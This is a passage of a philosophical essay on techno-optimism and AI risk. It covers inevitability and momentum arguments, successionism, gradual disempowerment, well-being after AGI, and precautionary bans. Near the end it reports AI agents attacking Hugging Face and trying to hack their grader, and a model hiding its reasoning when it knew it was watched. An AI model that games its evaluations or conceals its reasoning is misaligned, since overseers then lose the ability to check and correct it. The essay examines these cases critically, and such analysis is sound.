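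A bigger problem with applying the proviso to AI is that it covers only burdens on the person acting. Suppose a factory owner could cheaply make a lifesaving drug, but only by a process that might poison the town. The low cost to him doesn't settle whether he may go ahead, because the townspeople bear the risk. Much of the possible harm from superintelligence would likewise fall on people other than its developers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat controlling risk as a separate matter from sharing benefits, and suggest that developers may owe something to the people they expose to danger.

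Even if people have a duty to help, it need not be a duty to build AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh discuss an account of human rights on which duties to assist are imperfect, meaning that they are strict but leave people some choice in how to fulfil them. A researcher might work on malaria vaccines, or adapt existing AI models for places that companies neglect. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also doubt that markets alone will bring the benefits of AI to everyone, given that two billion people have no internet access. Nordhaus's estimate doesn't resolve this doubt, because it measures how much of the gain inventors fail to capture, not who receives it.

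### The claim that AI is inevitable

If advanced AI is coming anyway, the question of a duty may seem idle. Mechanize takes this view in "The future of AI is already written", which Drago quotes at length in order to rebut it. The company reasons as follows:

1. People develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order once the prerequisites exist.
2. They can give up a technology that has good substitutes, but they can't give up one that offers an overwhelming economic or military advantage.
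3. AI that fully replaces human workers offers such an advantage.
4. So someone will build it, whatever the rest of us do.
5. The only choice left is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

Mechanize also considers full automation desirable, so it wants to hasten it. To support its first premise, it compares the Spanish with the Aztecs. The two civilizations had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. To support the second, it argues that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also generate electricity, but many countries built and stockpiled nuclear weapons because no other weapon is nearly as powerful.

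Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, answers that the peoples of Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but never used it for transport. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These examples show that the order and timing of inventions can vary by centuries. They are weaker evidence that people can go without a useful technology forever, since the Spanish brought carts to Mexico. But Drago still has the stronger argument about pausing, because that dispute is mostly about timing.

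He also complains that Mechanize's theory is impossible to test, because whenever people decline a technology, the theory's defenders can say that the technology's advantage must not have been decisive.

AI is easier to control than the wheel because its supply chain depends on very few companies. In an interview with Nautilus, Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday explain that a single Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a single German company makes the optics for those machines. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train its GPT-6 Astra model, which would be hard to do in secret. He thinks a handful of governments could cut off the supply of new chips. Yet their plan assumes that the United States and China both want to stop, and Holliday says that political will may be the hardest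 part. Their evidence weakens the idea that physics and economics make AI development inevitable, but it doesn't establish whether rival governments will cooperate.

A single company may still see AI as inevitable, because its own withdrawal would not stop the others. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes a feeling of helplessness among the people who create AI and says some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. That supports a law or a treaty but gives nobody a reason to build AI faster.

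Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong belief that AI will inevitably transform society from a weak belief that it probably will. People can hold the strong belief without much technical support. In 1983 Vinge said he was more certain that superhuman machines would arrive than of how they would, and called the details "not important". Only the strong belief implies that trying to delay AI is pointless. Someone who thinks the transformation is only likely can prepare for it and still try to influence when it comes.

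### The momentum argument

The next argument reverses the last one, because it makes AI fragile. On 30 November 2026 a user of the LessWrong forum, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argued that a pause could lose superintelligence for good:

1. Two forces drive AI progress: the steady improvement of chips, known as Moore's law, and the rapid growth of investment.
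2. Investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and the mood of the market, and is hard to restart once it stops.
3. A pause would therefore probably cause an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress.
4. Never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of human extinction.
5. So people should go ahead now.

The second premise has some support. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026), more than $3.1 trillion has gone into American AI, and companies borrowed much of it against unproven revenues. Investors can also panic for reasons unrelated to safety. wolajacy mentions the crisis around Jensen Huang. The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* discusses whether his sudden exit from the chipmaker Nvidia would lead to a bust.

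If investment is this fragile, though, it could collapse even without a pause. A collapse might also do less lasting damage than wolajacy expects. The Indian Express's columnist recalls that telecom companies laid far too much optical fibre during the dot-com boom, and that it later made internet access cheap. The comparison is imperfect because AI chips go out of date faster than fibre, but buildings, power lines and published research would still be there when investors came back.

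The danger to investment also depends on the kind of pause. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a record share sale and announced its six-week delay eleven days after its shares began trading. It already had the money, and some smaller-scale research continued, so the episode is weak evidence about a halt of several years. Fithian and Holliday want a halt of about ten years. But under their plan, factories would make chips that can run existing models and can't practically train new ones, so AI companies would still have something to sell. Under Irving's plan, too, a lab would keep improving its products. Neither plan removes the danger, since investors are paying partly for models that don't exist yet, but both make a complete collapse less likely.

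Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies to the fear that a pause might never end. She compares people with this fear to a man on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as good as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. This is a good answer to the worry that people would forget about AI, but a weaker one to the worry that a ban would stay in law. A country might remember the promise of AI and still keep a ban, because the agency that enforces it and the workers it protects would lose if it were repealed.

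wolajacy's own first premise also makes "never" unlikely, since Moore's law would continue. Suppose superintelligence needed 1,000 times as much computing as companies can afford today, and the price of computing halved every two and a half years. Chips alone would close the gap in about 25 years, even if budgets never grew. A delay like that would matter a great deal to people who are old or ill now, but it is very different from losing superintelligence forever.

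### What is left to steer

The inevitability argument and the momentum argument can't both be right in their strong forms, because AI can't be certain to arrive whatever people do if a pause could prevent it.

Each also undermines the earlier reasons for building. If people are bound to develop the same technologies in the same way, a careful company changes who builds AI but very little about the result. The duty to provide AI's benefits is then only a duty to provide them sooner, since they would come anyway. Under the momentum argument, people keep some control but lose one of the main ways to use it, because a company that can never stop for fear of alarming its investors can't hold back a system it finds unsafe.

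Andreessen's manifesto has the same difficulty. He wants people to deliberately accelerate technology to ensure that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true, but if it were a law, it would hold without that effort. Drago makes a similar point about Mechanize, which is recruiting engineers to bring about a future it calls unavoidable, much as Marx wrote a pamphlet to start the revolution he thought history guaranteed.

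The best reply is that even if AI is bound to arrive, its direction is still open. Drago and others call putting this into practice differential technological development, which means choosing which technologies to develop first. Buterin's d/acc is a related idea. Nothing about computing requires tools for attacking software to come before tools for defending it. Governments and investors funded wind and solar power for years before either could compete with coal. Drago thinks people should build AI that helps workers do their jobs instead of replacing them, and build it soon, while ordinary workers still have wages to spend on it.

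Mechanize responds that AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them, so the direction is fixed in the long run as well. Drago doesn't deny this outright. He claims that assistive AI could keep people competitive for a long time, but they could still lose in the end. His reply therefore supports only the claim that people have some influence over the order in which capabilities arrive and over what protections exist by then.

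The argument that defences should arrive before threats justifies building some things, such as better vaccines and more secure software, but not speeding up everything, because which arrives first depends on their relative speed. If a defence needs ten years of work and the threat is six years away, people can close the gap by finishing the defence four years sooner, delaying the threat by four years, or doing some of each. An optimist who makes this argument has accepted that slowing some kinds of AI is one way to steer it.

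### Successionism

All these arguments except e/acc's assume that humans will be there to benefit. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and expected them to displace humanity. In *Robot* (1999) he advised people to give these machines every advantage and to "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

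Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, defended the succession of humans by AI in a 2023 talk. He later argued that humanity has no single authority or shared view that could decide its future, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power over time. He concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people, and he thinks we should prepare for this rather than resist it.

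His four steps are another inevitability argument with the same weakness, since governments can sign a treaty on one issue even when they disagree about most others. Even if all four are true, they show only that AI will take over. To welcome this, one must also believe that the successors would be worth having. Successionists often compare them to children, whom parents expect to outlive them. But children usually share much of their parents' nature and upbringing, and parents don't have to die or lose their homes to make room for them. An AI system might share none of our values. It might also have no experiences at all, and a universe containing only such systems would have nobody in it whose life was going well.

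Some accelerationists come close to this view. According to the founding e/acc notes, the movement has no particular loyalty to biological life as the basis for intelligence, and Land expected nothing human to survive. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase but insists that people will always control technology.

Successionism also differs from the handoverism that Mowshowitz opposes. Under a handover, AIs would govern, but people could go on living, perhaps very comfortably. Teslo sees even this as a break with the past, because Silicon Valley used to promise that technology would give people more control over their lives. Gradual disempowerment is another way people could lose control, by handing over one decision after another without anyone choosing that outcome.

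Buterin rejects both outcomes. He doubts that people would have much say in a world where superintelligent AIs looked after them like pets, and suggests that humans might keep up by linking their brains to computers. This could change people so much that some would no longer call them human. But unlike the successionists, he still holds that the people who build the future should take part in it.

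## Whether people would flourish after the transition

Buterin's hope that people will take part in the future they build belongs to a larger assumption behind most techno-optimism, that people will flourish after the transition. That assumption combines four claims:

1. Humanity survives.
2. People in general, and not only those who own AI, receive enough of the gains to live well.
3. People keep some real control over their own lives and over where society is going.
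4. People still find their lives worth living.

Each claim could fail even if the ones before it held. A government could feed and house everyone from the profits of AI but ignore what they wanted. People could be rich and free to vote but feel that their lives had no purpose. If each claim had a 90% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all four held would be only about 66%.

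### What Amodei predicts

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is one of the most detailed descriptions of a good future with AI. He assumes humanity survives because he is asking what happens if everything goes right. He discusses the dangers in a later essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what it could achieve in its first 5 to 10 years. Just as economists ask about labour, he asks whether more intelligence would raise output or whether something else is the bottleneck. For example, hiring pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly, so he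 expects AI to speed up some fields far more than others.

He is most confident about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a scientist who has made one great discovery also attracts more money and better students for the next. He also argues that some discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress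 into 5 to 10.

Amodei's predictions include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, cures for most mental illness, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He answers the objection that clinical trials would delay all this by arguing that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. He supports the lifespan prediction by noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, but he admits that most of this gain came from preventing early deaths. Slowing ageing is a different problem, and people might not know within ten years whether they had solved it.

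Amodei is less sure about poverty, because intelligence doesn't fix corruption and weak institutions as easily as it might cure a disease. He hopes that about half of the health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa in the same period to the income per person China had when he wrote. At that rate, the region's $2,000 per person would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would reach roughly China's level only at the end of his range. Population growth would lower both figures.

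He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it would help propagandists and secret police as well as their opponents. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and share the benefits with countries that support it. He expects people to stay employed for a while by doing whatever AI does badly, but not forever. He suggests that a universal basic income might then be a small part of the answer, and says nobody has yet imagined the rest well.

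Amodei's reasoning is therefore strongest on how large the gains could be, and much weaker on who would receive them and who would be in charge. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of ideas about life after AGI, includes a similar complaint about AI executives who talk mainly about curing cancer and solving energy problems. Even in a world of plenty, not everyone can have high status, and people would still have to settle who governs. The complaint is a little unfair to Amodei, who discusses governance and work at length, but he acknowledges that he has few answers.

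### A life without necessary work

Even if people survive, receive a generous income and keep their freedom, whether their lives would go well depends partly on what well-being is. Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of well-being, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter. For them, a life without work is as good as it feels, and a cure for depression could do more for people than any job. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users the convincing illusion of a wonderful life. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, so they seem to care about actually doing things as well as how their lives feel.

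On desire-satisfaction accounts, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Many people want to be useful. A mother who wants to support her children by her own work doesn't get what she wants if a machine supports them, even if the children do well. Technology might remove her desire, but few of us would say that a prisoner's life went well because a drug had made him content with his cell.

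Objective-list accounts of well-being hold that some things, such as health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A world without jobs would give people more time for their friends but fewer chances to achieve something that others need. Amodei thinks this loss is small. He believes meaning comes mostly from relationships, and says that when he tries to bike faster up a mountain, it doesn't matter to him that someone else is much better at it.

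In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom argues that with sufficiently advanced technology, people would lose not only their jobs but also their practical reasons for much of what they do in their free time. A cyclist who rides to keep fit could take a pill instead, and someone who studies Italian could have it written into her brain. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and this further loss "deep redundancy".

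He thinks people could still live well. They could feel great pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt goals that only their own effort can meet. In golf, for example, carrying the ball to the hole doesn't count. Other purposes would come from ties to people and traditions, such as cooking your grandmother's recipe to honour her memory, which a machine can't do for you even though it may cook the dish better.

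Danaher worries more about achievement. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he welcomes the end of paid work, because he thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them. But he fears that if machines also make scientific discoveries and solve moral and political problems, human action will no longer make much difference to what matters most. People could try to keep up by merging with machines, or turn to games and virtual worlds. Danaher prefers the second option, partly because people who merged with machines might stay trapped in competition for work. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Games take real skill, and players can make real friends even in a virtual world. But games might not satisfy someone who had hoped to do something like cure cancer.

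Evidence from people who don't work today is mixed. Unemployed people are usually much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, and lost income explains only part of the gap. But the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in German survey data that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied once they were classed as retired, even though they still had no job. Much of their unhappiness seems to have come from failing to do what society expected of them. That part might disappear if nobody had a job. However, people born after the transition couldn't look back on a working life, as most retired people can.

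### Whether more would be better

People can accept Amodei's forecasts and still reject his idea of a good life. Danaher calls this the values critique in his 2022 essay *Techno-Optimism*. Some critics prefer a simple life to one with more income and choice. Others say gains in one value may damage another. For example, people who live for centuries might become bored or reckless, and treatments that only the rich could afford might divide society into two classes.

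Danaher's main reply is a strategy he calls "pluralistic overwhelm". The optimist picks many values, such as health, education, wealth and equality, and argues that technology improves all of them. Danaher thinks a critic must then either admit that the good prevails or deny that anything has value. But a critic may instead care most about something that isn't on the list. For example, someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good life will not be persuaded by improvements in other things.

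Danaher takes a subtler objection, the treadmill critique, from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. In *The Sceptical Optimist* (2015), Agar draws on the finding that people get used to improvements in their lives. He argues that whole societies do this too, so what delighted one generation is normal to the next. If he is right, medicines and robots that would amaze us might leave our grandchildren about as satisfied as we are.

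Danaher answers that many goods don't depend on how satisfied people feel. A child who doesn't die of malaria is better off even if everyone around her takes her survival for granted, and he says a person who lives to 150 is better off than one who dies at 70. Agar concedes that satisfaction and subjective well-being may be the only values the critique affects. Danaher's reply works well for health and poverty, but much less well for the claim that people will find their lives worth living, which is partly about how satisfied they feel.

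Danaher has to rely on a second reply to support that claim. He takes it from David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology. Pearce argues that people's tendency to return to the same level of happiness is a biological trait that technology could change. If everyone's usual level were higher, they would be happier even after getting used to their circumstances. Amodei has similar hopes for neuroscience. Nobody has shown that this can be done safely for whole populations. If it can, people might feel content however badly society was otherwise going. A hedonist could welcome that, but it would give anyone who cares about control a new reason to worry.

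### Gradual disempowerment

People may lose control even if no AI system ever disobeys them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. Americans' consumer spending makes up about 70% of their country's GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces all of them, the argument runs as follows:

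1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
2. Wages shrink, so people lose influence both as workers, who can strike, and as customers, whose spending determines what companies make.
3. Governments come to live off taxes on AI profits and use AI to run their offices, police and armies, so they depend less on citizens' cooperation.
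4. The people who run companies and governments then have less reason to give the public what it wants.
5. Companies that profit from replacing people spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes the replacement harder to stop.
6. In the end, humans can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

Kulveit and colleagues support the third and fourth steps with the example of rentier states, countries whose governments are funded mainly by sources such as oil revenue. These governments don't depend on taxing citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. Replacing human police with AI would make this worse, because human officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture could also come to depend less on people. An ideology that kills off its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

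The outcome could be more or less severe. Under relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are now while AI makes nearly all the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence on the countries around them. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities, and this might end in extinction. Both outcomes would contradict the claim about control, and absolute disempowerment would also contradict the claim that people share in the gains.

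One remedy is to tax AI and give people the money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter version of the chain, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can't afford to live. Much of the response it proposes would come after AI is in use, and would include making sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues think that payments solve one problem but worsen another, because a citizen who lives on government payments has less power over the government than one whose taxes pay for it. Owning shares in AI companies may not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

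Existing democracies offer some reassurance. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly no longer work, and Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues. But workers have their own reasons to support pensions, since they expect to grow old. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its people still do the country's work, pay taxes and serve in its army. These cases show that institutions can keep serving people after one source of dependence on them weakens, but not what would happen if nearly all such sources weakened.

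A different reply is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that speeds up disempowerment and leave out the feedback that would slow it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decline to walk through. He also expects serious conflict to begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they think is coming. For example, bank customers who fear a collapse can cause one by withdrawing their money, even if the bank was sound. Jedlička calls a social upheaval set off by the expectation of superhuman AI a "social singularity".

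The campaigns to limit AI in 2026 support Jedlička's view that people won't just watch. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but they think it may fail because the companies people want to restrain will have more and more money to influence voters and officials. The two sides disagree about whether people will act while they still have the power to succeed. Jedlička's argument gives reason to think people are less likely to lose power without resisting, but it doesn't show that they would win the conflict or flourish during it.

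Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight, and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people from gradually losing influence to AI. Many of these measures would cost money, so companies would try to get around them, and countries that adopted them alone might fall behind. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes wouldn't be enough, since the owners' own incentives drive the process.

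### A narrow target

Even people who keep control could use it badly. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that avoiding catastrophe would still leave the future far short of how good it could be. They calculate the future's expected value by multiplying the chance that humanity survives by the value of the future if it does. If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures are on average 10% as good as they could be, the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

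MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the 10% figure, even for a rich and peaceful world, by arguing that a single moral mistake can remove most of a future's value. Many past societies considered themselves decent while they kept slaves. A future society might similarly mistreat vast numbers of conscious digital minds, or fill distant galaxies with something worthless. Small failures also compound quickly if a future's value is the product of several factors. A society that gets each of ten factors 80% right would then score about 11% overall.

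This argument depends on how one measures value. Someone who thinks a world of long, happy and free lives is already nearly as good as possible will think many possible futures come close to the best one, but almost any ordinary utopia falls far short on views where every additional galaxy of flourishing beings adds more value. The argument also doesn't refute techno-optimism as Danaher defines it, because good could greatly outweigh bad in a future only a tenth as good as the best one.

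Even if people would flourish in only a narrow range of futures, they are more likely to reach one if they aim for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone will come to share the correct moral view, but they see some hope in trade between people with different values. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* includes a proposal for such a trade. People who care about families and sacred places mostly want the Earth and the near future, while those who want to create as much value as possible care more about distant galaxies, so each group might get about 99% of what it wants.

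MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people are likely to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be, rather than choosing a utopia now. Such a society would be safe from extinction and would avoid irreversible decisions, but safety may itself require them. For example, a world government strong enough to prevent catastrophe might be impossible to remove.

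### Taking part as a means or an end

Viatopia is one of several positive visions of life after AGI. The 2026 survey sorts them into five overlapping groups. The survey leaves out successionism because people disagree about whether it is a positive vision.

| Vision | How things would go well | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance and cooperation | AI makes resources plentiful and bargaining cheap, so fighting is no longer worth it | Nobody gains overwhelming power first, and defence is easier than attack |
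| Liberal pluralism | Communities follow their own ideas of a good life, and anyone may leave | Someone can enforce the right to leave, even against superintelligence |
| Waypoint futures, including viatopia | People put off irreversible choices until they understand more | The benefit of learning exceeds the cost of delay |
| Cosmic bargains | Humans agree with their AI successors to keep a limited part of the universe | Humans have something to bargain with, and the deal lasts |
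| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and acts on it | AI can do this without distorting what they want |

Most of these visions describe the final state of society but include little about how to reach it. This is a serious gap because people who expect everyone to be rich and secure later have a reason to grab power while they still can. The visions also leave unclear whether humans would make the important decisions or only benefit from them.

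The second issue is whether taking part in decisions is valuable in itself or only as a means to good results. Suppose preference extrapolation worked perfectly, and AI gave people exactly the society they would have chosen after long reflection. People would lose something by giving up decisions only if taking part in them is valuable in itself. In one vision in the survey, agency is part of human well-being, so a handover to well-aligned AI is worse than a future in which people keep deciding. Supporters of this vision would build AI tutors and tools that help people think, and avoid AI agents that act for them.

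People already give up control without feeling harmed. A patient lets a surgeon decide what to do while she is unconscious, but she chose the operation and will be in charge again when she wakes up. After a permanent handover to AI, people would not get control back. People also differ in which decisions they care about. Someone who mainly values running her own life might be happy under an AI government that left her alone, but someone who values collective self-government would not be, even though one voter among millions already has little influence over a country.

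Keeping people involved in decisions also has a practical benefit, whether or not agency is valuable in itself. If an AI system claimed to have worked out what humanity really wants, people who no longer made any decisions would have little ability to check the claim or correct a mistake. A defender of preference extrapolation could answer that people also make terrible moral mistakes, and that individual AI assistants, each serving its owner's present values, might never reveal an error that everyone shared.

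Neither view of participation is by itself an argument for building AI. If participation is only a means, its value depends on its results. If it is an end, most people can't get it by joining an AI company, because few can work at the frontier. They could participate more if the public had a say over AI, which would have to include the power to refuse. If Mechanize is right that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, even an optimist who values participation for its own sake may want rules to prevent that outcome.

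## The case for holding back

A government that wants to stop AI from displacing people may have to act before anyone can prove the harm, because people who lose their influence might be unable to win it back. The usual defence of acting this early is the precautionary principle. Andreessen calls the principle an enemy, but some versions of it would block most frontier AI, while others would hardly restrict it.

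### Weak and strong precaution

In 1992, governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration. Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Because the rule is this narrow, someone could accept it and still want AI to develop at full speed, as long as governments also paid for protections such as monitoring for new pathogens.

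The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, goes much further. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, calls for precautionary measures whether or not they are cost-effective, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under the Rio wording, OpenAI couldn't defeat a testing law merely by pointing out that scientists disagree about the danger of AI. The Wingspread wording would require OpenAI to show that its next model was safe before training it, which nobody currently knows how to do.

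The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason to lean towards caution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He held that when the stakes are high enough, people should give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of success. His argument has three main steps:

1. Evolution takes small steps and can survive its mistakes, but modern technology takes large steps whose effects may reach the whole planet.
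2. A technology gains momentum as it spreads, so people can choose freely only at the start.
3. People may gamble with what is their own, but humanity's existence doesn't belong to anyone now alive, so nobody may stake it.

Jonas allowed one exception, for a leader who risks everything to prevent a supreme evil rather than to improve a life that is already tolerable. Techno-optimists can answer that AI would prevent evils too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a cure would rescue a patient like him. Jonas's exception still wouldn't clearly apply, because the gamble would endanger everyone in order to save some individuals.

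The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution gives no guidance because it forbids every option. A regulator who blocks a new drug may protect some patients from side effects but leave others to die of the disease, so a rule against anything that might do harm prohibits both approving the drug and blocking it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They find vivid dangers easier to imagine, mind losing what they have more than missing out on something new, and tend to think of nature as benign. The objection also applies to AI, since training a powerful model might lead to a catastrophe and not training it might leave someone without a cure. Sunstein would still keep a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, as long as regulators also consider the downsides of the precautions.

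In 2004 Max More, the philosopher at the centre of the Extropians, proposed the proactionary principle as a replacement. It starts from people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. They must count the benefits people would go without, keep any restriction in proportion to the likely harm, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones. The principle avoids Sunstein's objection because it weighs the consequences of acting against those of not acting. But dealing with known threats first works well only when people can learn from their mistakes, and human extinction would remain a hypothetical threat until it happened.

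### Precaution under Rawls's conditions

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend precaution against objections like Sunstein's. He relied on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose building superintelligence quickly would go either wonderfully or fatally, and holding back would leave life somewhere between tolerable and good. Maximin favours holding back, even if the chance of the fatal outcome is one in a billion. Maximin would be absurd as a general rule, since it would also rule out crossing the road to meet a friend.

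John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it made sense only in special circumstances. Gardiner would apply precaution only when Rawls's three conditions hold, along with a fourth of his own:

1. People don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to distrust them.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
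4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

AI meets the first condition fairly well. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, while Andreessen dismissed the idea of AI deciding to kill people and Yudkowsky thought disaster nearly certain. There are no earlier superintelligences whose behavior could settle the disagreement. Amodei also thought the risk depends on people's choices, which is another reason to distrust any single figure. Still, someone who trusts her own rough estimate could weigh the expected gains and losses without needing maximin.

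The requirement of realism became easier to meet in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is still a forecast, and the damage would fall far short of extinction, but Gardiner requires only that an outcome be credible, even if it is unlikely.

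Extinction is clearly unacceptable, as the third condition requires, but holding back might lead to it too. If one country pauses and a careless rival then builds superintelligence, everyone could still die. The two options would then have equally bad worst outcomes, so maximin would give no reason to prefer the pause. A worldwide halt that inspectors could verify would largely avoid this problem, so Gardiner's principle supports a treaty much better than it supports one company stopping alone.

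Optimists mainly reject the second condition, because they deny that the status quo is an acceptable minimum. Roughly 60 million people die each year, mostly from diseases that optimists hope AI will help cure. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and such a patient cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. Optimists can add that nobody can guarantee even the minimum, since a nuclear war or engineered pandemic could devastate a world that had given up AGI.

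Supporters of precaution can reply that a pause would delay most of the gains without losing them. They can also make the cautious option better than the status quo by letting people keep existing AI and continue building safer kinds. This still wouldn't help anyone who died during the delay and whom only more advanced AI could have saved. Whether the minimum is acceptable therefore depends partly on how long people hold back and which kinds of AI they give up.

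### Banning superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need Gardiner's principle, because they don't think the outcome is very uncertain. They argue that engineers make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and can't read its aims off those numbers. Training may therefore produce aims that only partly match what the engineers wanted. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. A superintelligence with strange aims would probably compete with people for the resources they live on, and it would be better at getting them. Engineers would also have only one attempt, because methods they had tested on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a system able to kill everyone.

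Yudkowsky and Soares propose a strict treaty under which inspectors would monitor every large collection of AI chips. They suggest setting the threshold for monitoring as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Researchers could no longer publish ways to make AI more efficient, and governments would be ready to destroy an illegal data centre by force.

Other prohibitionists set conditions for lifting a ban. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

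MacAskill has objected that evolution is a poor comparison because it had no plan, whereas developers can choose what to train on, test how a model behaves in new situations and correct what they find. Amodei adds that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. Both replies depend on dangerous faults showing up while they are still fixable. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this, because it was a warning that killed nobody. But developers also need reliable tests, and Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

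A reader who finds Yudkowsky and Soares only partly convincing will have a harder time deciding whether a ban is worthwhile. Almost any ban is worthwhile if disaster is 95% likely, but if it is 10% likely, the answer depends on how much would be lost under the ban, the subject on which optimists have the most to say.

### Keeping the tools

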